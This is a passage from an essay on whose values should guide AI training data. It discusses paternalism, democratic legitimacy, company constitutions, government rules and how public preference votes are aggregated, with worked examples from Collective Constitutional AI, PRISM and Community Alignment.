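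Each state in UNESCO has one vote regardless of its population, and some of the governments that voted were not democratically elected. Even in democracies, few people choose a government for its position on AI ethics. Negotiators also have an incentive to use words that every government can accept, which is the source of vagueness that Mittelstadt identified.

Parts of the UNESCO text are fairly specific. For example, it rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet governments widely accused of mass surveillance voted for the text. It is unclear whether the ban on social scoring would cover Hagendorff's method of selecting safe drivers, since that depends on whether the method ranks people or only their behaviour.

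The recommendation is not legally binding, though member states are expected to report on what they have done to follow it. Citizens and journalists can therefore hold a government to it, but it does not give the dialect speaker a right to have her community's writing restored.

National governments often adopt principles on similar terms. Australia published an ethics framework in 2019, and its federal government and some state governments have since adopted it. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* notes that following such guidelines is mostly optional. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* reports that several governments adopted principles around 2020 and that more detailed guidance on applying them followed.

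A legislature can debate a particular rule, such as a duty to test whether a filter removes more of one group's harmless writing than another's. Opponents can propose amendments, courts can enforce the resulting law, and a later majority can repeal it. This process comes closer to a democratic decision about a selection criterion than endorsing fairness does. Fewer than one in five of the government documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed proposed legally binding rules.

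## Who has the right to choose values for everyone

Published principles leave most selection criteria open, so someone still has to decide what goes into the training data. Hagendorff expects critics to call his coalition paternalistic. He describes paternalism as the view that more competent or rational people may make decisions for others, for their benefit but without their consent. He has two replies to this criticism.

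### The common good, and values already built in

He first replies that the selection would benefit as many people as possible. Paternalists usually claim this, often sincerely. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress may have kind motives, but the patient can still object that the decision was hers to make.

Selecting whose behavior an AI learns from is easier to defend against the charge of paternalism when the selection protects people from one another. A self-driving car trained on careful drivers mainly protects pedestrians and other motorists. John Stuart Mill thought that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, and his principle would allow a rule against reckless driving. The charge does apply to an online shop that learns only from health-conscious customers, because it protects shoppers from their own taste for unhealthy food.

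Hagendorff also replies that technology embeds values anyway. Small groups of developers already make choices for millions or billions of users, so he thinks the question is whether they choose carelessly or with care. He is right that no option is neutral, since training on everything gives the most influence to the people who write the most. But developers could both choose with care and consult the people affected, and the fact that they seldom do so now doesn't justify leaving those people out. Care may even make matters worse if the values are mistaken, because a careful company would apply a bad criterion consistently to everything, whereas careless choices don't all favour the same values.

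He adds that his method is partly "bottom-up", because the model learns how to behave from examples, much as a child does. But the developer still picks the examples, so the model doesn't have much freedom, like a child whose parents choose every book and playmate.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if the coalition did know best, that would not give it a right to decide, according to the philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007). Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. But he calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill.

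Estlund thinks a justification for power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others, so a Nazi's objection carries no weight. But many mistaken views remain qualified. He argues that even if the pope had a direct line to God, that would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

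*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) argues against giving college graduates or economists more votes. Reasonable citizens could doubt that extra education has the promised benefits, given the history of such matters. The essay takes no position on whether these doubts are justified, because reasonable doubt is enough to defeat the justification for unequal votes. Hagendorff's proposal that social media platforms train their recommendations on data from people with higher education is open to the same doubt.

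Defenders of expertise have a good answer. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes a response by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that badly informed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. His argument is about who should be kept from power over others, so it does not require experts to have any special right to rule. The same reasoning applies well to the car case, where a developer who drops the recordings of drunk drivers keeps the car from learning from them without giving sober drivers authority over anyone.

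In Estlund's own theory, a legitimate procedure must also tend to reach good decisions. He argues that if only fairness mattered, tossing a coin would be as good as holding an election, because everyone would be equally unable to change the result. His model is the jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding out who is guilty.

Expert witnesses testify to a jury but don't vote on its verdict. A traffic psychologist could have the same role in choosing driving data, explaining which habits cause crashes and leaving other people to decide how much delay to accept for safety.

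Moral expertise is harder to use in this way. According to *Authority and Expertise*, obeying an expert helps only people who can identify what the expert requires more easily than they can judge the reasons themselves. Anyone can compare a traffic psychologist's predictions with accident records, but to check whether somebody is "morally versed", you would already need to know which moral views are right.

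Democracy may fail Estlund's test too, because some reasonable people doubt that majorities choose well. Estlund answers that democracy does better than chance, and better than any other procedure that qualified people could generally accept. A critic can dispute his claim about what people could accept.

### Should extreme text count for less?

Hagendorff suggests that platforms could infer whether users have radical political or religious views and consider this when assessing their data. According to a report he cites, committees inside Facebook urged the company to lower the recommendation scores of very active users on the far left and far right, but its leaders refused. He thinks the committees' advice matched his own proposal perfectly.

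A developer might have 1,000 documents by writers whom a classifier has labelled extreme. Of these, 200 incite violence and 800 are peaceful, including pacifist pamphlets, calls to abolish a monarchy and sermons from a sect that refuses blood transfusions. The table shows the number of documents of each kind multiplied by their weight in training.

| Choice | Inciting text | Peaceful text |
|---|---|---|
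| Keep everything at full weight | 200 | 800 |
| Give every extreme writer a weight of 0.25 | 50 | 200 |
| Remove what an imperfect filter flags as incitement | 20 | 720 |

As in the car case, judging conduct works better than judging the person. The imperfect filter removes 90 per cent of the incitement and wrongly removes 10 per cent of the peaceful text. Giving less weight to extreme writers does worse on both measures, and incitement still makes up a fifth of the remaining text.

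Filtering cannot settle whether the peaceful sermons should count in full. They may help a model explain the faith to a nurse, but the model might also repeat them to a frightened parent as medical advice.

An expert who is unsure which moral view is right could still try to choose values for everyone alone. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a rule for this called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The expert might consider one view that puts religious freedom first and another that puts preventing harm first. They decide how likely each view is to be true, score each option on each view, and pick the option with the highest weighted total.

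| Choice for the sermons | Score if freedom comes first | Score if preventing harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 10 | −20 |
| Reduced weight | 4 | 5 |
| Removal | −10 | 10 |

An expert who gives the first view a 60 per cent chance of being right gets these totals:

Full weight: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Reduced weight: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

Removal: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2

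Reduced weight wins, although neither view ranks it first. At 90 per cent, full weight would win by 7 to 4.1. The method makes the expert's reasoning explicit, but the preacher has no particular reason to accept the expert's percentages.

### Three fair procedures and a fourth

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that someone who had discovered the true moral theory still could not prove it to everyone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building that theory into powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and examines three candidates.

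One approach is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate, since writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all found grounds for them. He sees two difficulties. First, rights against interference have wide support but leave many choices open, while rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. Second, human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system.

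Both difficulties arise with extreme text. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects religion and expression, and requires states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement. Removing documents that contain such incitement therefore has fairly wide support, though the United States entered a reservation to that requirement because of its free speech protections. The covenant has no rule for how much weight a company should give a peaceful sermon.

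Another option is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own beliefs or place in society. You might be the preacher, a patient who wants a transfusion, or the child of a believer. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want safe systems and, more tentatively, human control and rules that favour the worst-off. They might keep the sermons in the training data, so that the model can describe the faith accurately, but insist that its medical answers be based on medical evidence.

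The preacher may object that the veil of ignorance hides what matters most to him. If he believes that a transfusion endangers a person's soul, ignoring that belief is hardly neutral. It is also unclear whether the patient or the despised religious minority is worse off. In practice, somebody has to imagine what people behind the veil would say, and that may be the developer.

Still, the exercise has a practical advantage because, as *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points out, the public can evaluate principles more easily than complex datasets of individual choices. Most people could form a view on whether a filter should keep peaceful religious writing, but few would read 800 documents to find out what it does.

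Gabriel's last option is social choice, which means combining individual views. He distinguishes between an AI system that continually combines people's preferences and a democratic process in which people discuss and vote on the system's principles. He notes that preferences can be malicious or inconsistent, and that no rule for combining rankings meets every reasonable condition. The sect's small size is a further problem. If its members make up 0.2 per cent of the population, a representative survey of 1,000 people would include about two of them.

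In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) say that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes. They criticise two common aims, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give a system too little guidance when several parties are involved. For example, a "harmless" chatbot might have to choose between offending a preacher and misleading a patient. They also argue that both aims give too little weight to the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected.

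Their account concerns "the fair treatment of claims", in the words of the paper's subtitle. A fair process for deciding how to use the sermons would consider both the preacher's claim to an accurate account of his faith and the patient's claim to sound medical information. Principles can vary with the setting, so an AI tutor in religious studies could draw on the sermons more heavily than an AI hospital assistant. This is better than giving the sermons the same weight for every purpose, but a developer who removes them before pretraining has made the choice for both systems.

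*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* borrows the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Where a life is at risk, the patient's claim would outweigh the preacher's, even if only one user in a million were affected. A simple vote would not account for this difference in strength. But people who disagree about the soul will also disagree about how strong the two claims are, so deciding their strength also requires a fair process.

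### The case against more participation

"Democratizing AI" can mean several things, including letting everybody use it. *Democratising AI* warns that this is not always desirable, because some tools could help people to discover new toxins. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, is concerned with public participation in governing AI. He opposes involving more people in more decisions about it, for five reasons:

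1. The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy.
2. Participation would duplicate existing institutions.
3. It takes a lot of time and money, which itself leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that led people to call for it.

Governments need legitimacy because they can force people to obey. A cookbook editor has no such power, so people don't generally expect a public vote on the recipes. A company choosing training data for an AI may seem more like the editor than the government.

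Steingrüber and Baum ask when the people who set an AI system's rules are coercing its users. If a shopping assistant refuses to order meat, its owner can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, so nobody has coerced her. If that assistant became the standard way to shop and was hard to avoid, she would no longer be free to buy meat. Whoever set the rule would then be coercing her through the AI.

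On this view, a developer who wants to avoid the demand for legitimacy could help give people a choice between differently trained systems. This choice is harder to provide for pretraining data than for a shopping assistant, because developers often reuse the same public corpora and filters. Five chatbots trained on text filtered with the same blocklist do not offer much choice. Being able to switch also does not help people who are not users, such as a pedestrian who cannot choose which training data guide an approaching car.

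Himmelreich's point about existing institutions is strong for questions a legislature has already decided, such as speed limits, but weaker for filters that few legislators have heard of. Public participation would also take a lot of time. If 500 people each spent two hours on each of 50 criteria, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and people with spare time would be more likely to take part. Paying a smaller random sample to consider only the disputed criteria would reduce both problems.

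The charge of short-sightedness is plausible too. A public meeting might focus on a celebrity's banned posts and never discuss the dialect text that a blocklist removes. Good briefing materials would help, though whoever writes them gains influence. As for injustice, a group that a filter harms may need an enforceable right to fair treatment more than an invitation to a workshop. But somebody must still decide what counts as fair, and the group has a strong claim to take part in that decision.

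In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. They add that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means, which helps explain why the two sides can misunderstand each other. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A regulator answerable to an elected legislature could review the criteria for selecting training data without mass participation.

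### What legitimacy would require of data selection

These arguments support five demands, which should be stricter for a system that people cannot avoid than for a hobbyist's chatbot.

The developer should define which public it means, because nobody can check a claim to democratic consensus without knowing whose consensus it is. Consulting everyone may be impossible for a chatbot sold in 100 countries, but the developer could at least state which groups it consulted and which it left out.

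Members of that public should have equal standing. Estlund's argument rules out giving the "morally versed" more power because they claim to know better, but it still allows experts to serve as witnesses. Equal standing doesn't require giving every claim equal attention, since the patient has more at stake than somebody who merely dislikes the sect.

The people who select training data should give public reasons, which people with different beliefs can weigh. For example, they could justify excluding sermons by saying that a model may repeat them as medical advice, but not by calling them heresy. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems deployed in settings where norms of equal citizenship apply must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and give particular attention to the worst-off.

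Some limits should hold whatever the majority wants. If a survey of 1,000 people includes only two members of a sect, they can't outvote the rest, so a rule against removing peaceful religious writing from training data because it is unpopular has to be set independently of the vote.

People also need a way to contest and revise decisions. Steingrüber and Baum point out that every democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as who may vote, which somebody could reasonably reject. Choosing those rules by another vote would raise the same question again. Letting people challenge the rules does not end this regress, but it lets those who lost under a bad rule try to change it. Revisions to training data are slow to take effect because, although a company can change its filter in a day, restored text has no effect until the company trains a model on it. The company can also restore only the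 text it kept.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that a deeply divided public may agree on too little to guide a machine. The jury model partly addresses this worry, because people can accept a verdict they disagree with if the trial was fair and they could appeal. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two and preventing monopolies.

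### What companies publish

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it to produce training examples and rank answers, so it serves as a selection criterion for fine-tuning. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. Businesses and users can change many defaults but not OpenAI's most basic rules.

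Both companies want even-handed treatment of contested political questions, and both explain many of their choices in detail. This does much to provide public reasons. Publishing revised versions also lets outsiders see what has changed.

Both companies fall short on equal standing. They have invited comments from outsiders, but they decide what to do with them. When the parties Claude answers to diverge on safety, Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes the final say. It denies that this reflects any special wisdom and points to the laws and norms that make it responsible for the model. This avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but legal responsibility for a product is a weaker basis for choosing values than authorisation by the people the product affects.

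Neither document sets out its company's pretraining filters, so the preacher could read a promise of even-handedness without learning whether his sermons stayed in the training data.

Even published rules leave much to the discretion of whoever applies them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that written principles conflict or make no difference in a substantial share of preference judgements. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters with judges who interpret vague laws, and warns that if no one scrutinises the raters' choices, a company can create a false impression of ethical compliance. Publishing a sample of difficult decisions, with reasons, would help people see how a company interprets its own rules.

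*Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (MINT Research, 2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that constitutional AI and human feedback cannot make controversial outputs politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a model, and can be used no matter who chooses the values. For example, the public could write a constitution, and experts could tell the raters what to prefer.

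This reply leaves the companies open to criticism, because their own staff decide what goes into the documents. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, reads Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* as making the criticism that training AI on privately chosen values is insufficient, however well a company does it, because the public never deliberated about them. The criticism seems too strong for a small product with many rivals. It is more persuasive when a few companies supply most chatbots, since a dissatisfied user can only switch to another company that also chooses the values itself.

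### What governments require

Governments can make binding rules about training data, but their legitimacy varies widely. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued security requirements for public generative AI services. Under these requirements, a company should not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of the source's content is illegal or harmful. An appendix lists 31 risks, including inciting separatism, promoting extremism, and discrimination based on ethnicity or belief. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

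China's 5 per cent rule can remove much lawful text. If 600 of the 10,000 posts on a religious minority's forum break the rules, the company must reject the whole forum, including the 9,400 posts that comply. A ban on discrimination offers the minority some protection, but officials could treat a peaceful demand for self-government as separatism. The rules are more public and specific than those of most companies, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that set them and have little freedom to campaign against its definition of harm.

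In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into contracts, obtain documentation from suppliers, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

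The order has advantages over a company's constitution because an elected president issued it, Congress or a later president can reverse it, and people can challenge it in court. But it names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma, so many Americans will not accept its account of neutrality as a public reason. Its two principles may also conflict. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on truthful statements tended to favour left-leaning statements, and correcting that tilt might make a supplier's model less truthful on some topics.

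The order does not directly specify which documents developers must keep, and it lets them sell other models to the public. But training a separate model for the government is expensive. If a company instead changes its data to suit federal buyers and sells the same model everywhere, it will apply the president's idea of neutrality to people abroad, who had no vote in his election.

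## How public judgements are collected and turned into training criteria

A developer that wants the public to have a say in its training data has to turn thousands of separate opinions into one rule that a computer can apply. Suppose a company asks the public how its data should treat the peaceful sermons of the sect that refuses blood transfusions. It would have to do the following:

1. Recruit people from the public it has in mind.
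2. Frame the question, including the background information and the options.
3. Collect judgements, as votes, rankings or choices between sample answers.
4. Combine them with an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision.
5. Write the decision as a criterion that a filter or a rater can apply.
6. Train a model on data selected by that criterion.
7. Check the model's behaviour against what people said.

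Combining the judgements may look like simple arithmetic, but two reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

### Majority rule and the Borda count

Suppose 100 people rank three options. Option A keeps the sermons at full weight, B gives them less weight, and C removes them. Fifty-five people rank the options A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

A wins by majority, because 55 people prefer it to B and the same 55 prefer it to C. A Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot:

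A: 55 × 2 + 45 × 0 = 110

B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145

C: 55 × 0 + 45 × 1 = 45

B wins this count because everybody ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last.

The Borda count may suit a company looking for a compromise, but the result depends on which options are listed. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45 under either rule, so an option that nobody ranks first can change the winner. Voters can also gain by misstating their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 110 points, against 100 for C and 90 for B.

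### What ordinary preference training computes

Developers who train on preference data rarely choose an aggregation rule, but the training procedure applies one anyway. A standard reward model learns from many people's comparisons without data on who made each one, so it has to merge their views into a single score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain assumptions, the model ranks answers by their Borda count.

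When people compare answers in pairs, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. In the sermon example, A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons against each of B and C, so its average is 0.55. B wins 45 per cent against A and all of them against C, so its average is 0.725. C's average is 0.225, which gives the order B, A, C, the same as in the points table.

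The result follows from how training sets the scores. The reward model gives each answer a a score u(a) and predicts that a will beat b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)). Apart from a small penalty on extreme scores, training settles where each answer's predicted wins match its observed wins:

sum over b of σ(u(a) − u(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people chose a over b. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of being chosen over each rival, so the left side is larger for that answer. The right side, which is the Borda count before averaging, must then be larger too.

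The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. In practice, none of these assumptions fully holds. Unequal pairing alone can change the winner. If 90 per cent of the comparisons in the sermon example were between A and B, with the rest divided equally between the other two pairs, A would get the highest score instead of B. The theorem also covers only the reward model's ranking, which a chatbot trained with that model may not follow perfectly.

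Pairwise choices also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 users each lose one point of benefit from the information and 20 poorer users each gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of the choices favour omitting the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

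If people's judgements differ only by random noise, and that noise is of the same kind for every answer, preference training ranks the answers by average benefit. But no method that uses only comparisons between answers can always recover that ranking. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but it would encourage them to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

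Their method gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, so that disagreement remains visible. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When their model judged answers by the low end of the range, it did so for 13 per cent, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The disagreement in this data came from two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, but a developer could use the same method to look for questions that divide the public.

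### Counting groups as well as people

A simple count can also let a large group outvote a small one on everything. Suppose a group of 800 people and a group of 200 vote on two statements about how a chatbot should behave.

| | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Share of everyone | Group rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
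| Second statement | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement has more supporters in total, 760 against 700, but the second scores higher when the two groups' rates of support are multiplied, because a low rate in either group lowers the product.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used this product, called group-aware consensus, to decide which of the public's statements should guide a chatbot. Their participants fell into two groups, and the lowest score that qualified was about 0.723. A statement therefore needed at least 72.3 per cent support in each group, and about 85 per cent in each if support was equal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The 0.723 threshold is much stricter than a bare majority, but people who voted against a qualifying statement would still get a chatbot guided by it.

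The score falls as the number of groups rises, so 85 per cent support in every group gives 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four. A group of ten people counts for as much as a group of 990, which lets a small faction block a popular statement. The program forms the groups from people's votes, not from their religion, dialect or race. If speakers of a minority dialect mostly vote like everybody else, the program will spread them across the larger groups, and their objection to one rule may hardly affect the score.

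### What four projects did with public input

Huang and colleagues ran one of four large projects that collected people's judgements about chatbots. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's Model Spec. The other two projects released preference data for others to use. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe their dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe theirs, called Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

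| Project | Participants | Judgements | What the input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 adults in the United States | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | A written constitution and the training of an experimental model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Rankings of four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts per person | Some of the written rules in the Model Spec |
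| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Ratings of 68,371 answers from 21 models | No company's rules or model directly, but it supplied training data |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | No company's rules or model directly, but it supplied training data |

All four concern how a chatbot should answer. Participants were not asked which documents a pretraining filter should remove, so even a perfect count of their votes would not settle whether to remove the sermons.

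### A constitution written from public votes

Huang and colleagues worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They recruited a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because of limits in the survey company's data. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after finding problems with the responses in a pilot. They cite a poll in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and assume that the exclusion did not bias the sample much. This assumption is doubtful, because the other 42 per cent will also live with AI and may want different things from it.

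Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. Before adding a statement, each person had to vote on at least 30 others, or on all those available if there were fewer. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and suggestions that a constitution could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

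The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities.

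The researchers trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models scored almost the same in mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent) and on a broad test of knowledge and language (72.3 and 72.4 per cent), and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed slightly in harmlessness, equivalent to one winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, but the paper labels that score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model the raters thought was safer.

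Changing the constitution changed the model, but the experiment does not show which feature of the constitution was responsible. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly discouraged bad behaviour and repeated some ideas several times. Training a third model on Anthropic's constitution, rewritten in the public's style, would separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of the wording.

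The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political opinion questions more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the views of every American political group. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people may want a chatbot to keep its opinions on abortion to itself even if they have strong opinions of their own.

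Nobody asked the participants whether the finished model behaved as they had wanted, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed the constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle from this project on respect for disability rights to its constitution. The public's input therefore had a small effect on a commercial product, but the votes did not bind the company. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the experiment proved participation feasible, but argues that the principles must be set through public mechanisms to have democratic legitimacy.

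Anthropic consulted more than a dozen external experts on its January 2026 constitution, including two from Harvard, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that the document was not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

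OpenAI asked people to judge example answers instead of reading its rules, the Model Spec. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their choices. Three of the answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and one came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had a later model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

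People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and the model might have matched people's choices without the Model Spec. Having it rank the answers again without the document would show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

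Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Changes that affected the highest-priority rules were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

The input therefore changed a written rule. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so a change in it may eventually affect a model's behaviour. But the report on the survey does not compare models trained before and after the changes.

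### Who rates the answers, and which answers they see

PRISM's main contribution is evidence about how much the choice of raters matters. Kirk and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them £9 an hour. They asked participants to talk to chatbots about their own values, something controversial in their community, and anything they liked. Participants disagreed widely even about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their values, rating it 54 out of 100 on average.

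The researchers then simulated panels choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from the American participants, had each panel pick the model its members rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Panels of ten were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a poor model. All-male panels made worse choices for the population than representative panels did.

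Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but this average can mislead, because their choices were worse for people who were not white. Any single choice would also have left most people preferring another model, since even the most popular one had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

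Including more people doesn't help if the answers they want aren't among the options. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to represent different values. For example, someone who asks for help with grief might prefer an answer that draws on religious faith or one that does not. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English gave mostly secular, individualistic answers, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The main analysis left out cases in which people chose a default answer from Meta's Llama model, so it may overstate the gap between people and models.

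The researchers tested whether this sameness limits training. They took prompts from PRISM and had an automated judge choose the answers that best expressed a particular value, such as tradition. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed that value hardly more than the originals did. When one model had to write four answers representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models expressed it better than the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Because people made none of the choices, the experiment shows which preferences a model can learn, not which ones people hold.

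Zhang and colleagues used the more varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset. Through a data-labelling company, they paid people $28 to $90 an hour to compare the answers. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so later users can apply different aggregation rules to the same judgements, though anyone who trains a model on the data still has to choose a rule.

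### Trials and proposals from 2026

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tries to correct the mix of raters during training. It uses sortition, which means choosing a panel by lot so that it resembles the population, to change how PRISM's ratings are used in the training data of experimental models. To test the models, the researchers generated 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses in the constitution from Huang and colleagues' project and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers.

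This is a fairly independent check because the clauses and the ratings came from different people. However, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and marked the answers, so its interpretation of a vague clause influenced both. Showing some of the answers to the public would reveal whether they interpret the clause the same way.

*PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same ratings to fit a model to each person's preferences. Personalisation could avoid many arguments about aggregation, since the preacher and an atheist could each have the tone they like. But it could not settle what the hospital's chatbot should tell a patient, or how a car should treat pedestrians.

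Other recent work proposes procedures that nobody has yet tried with the public. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a national AI constitution should mark each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested rule would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's, with a record of who supported each and why. A rule would count as contested only if the disagreement was about values, was shared by a group and persisted after informed discussion. The people who lost a vote on the sermons could then see their alternative in the document, where it would be available for the next revision.

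Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee in charge acted in good faith. This result depends on how the simulation defined good and bad faith, and real disputes about sermons or slurs usually involve sincere people on both sides.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public, and a company would have to train its models on one of them to win federal contracts. This would give a panel's decision more force than it had in any of the four projects. But a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have a 13 per cent chance of having no members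 on the council.

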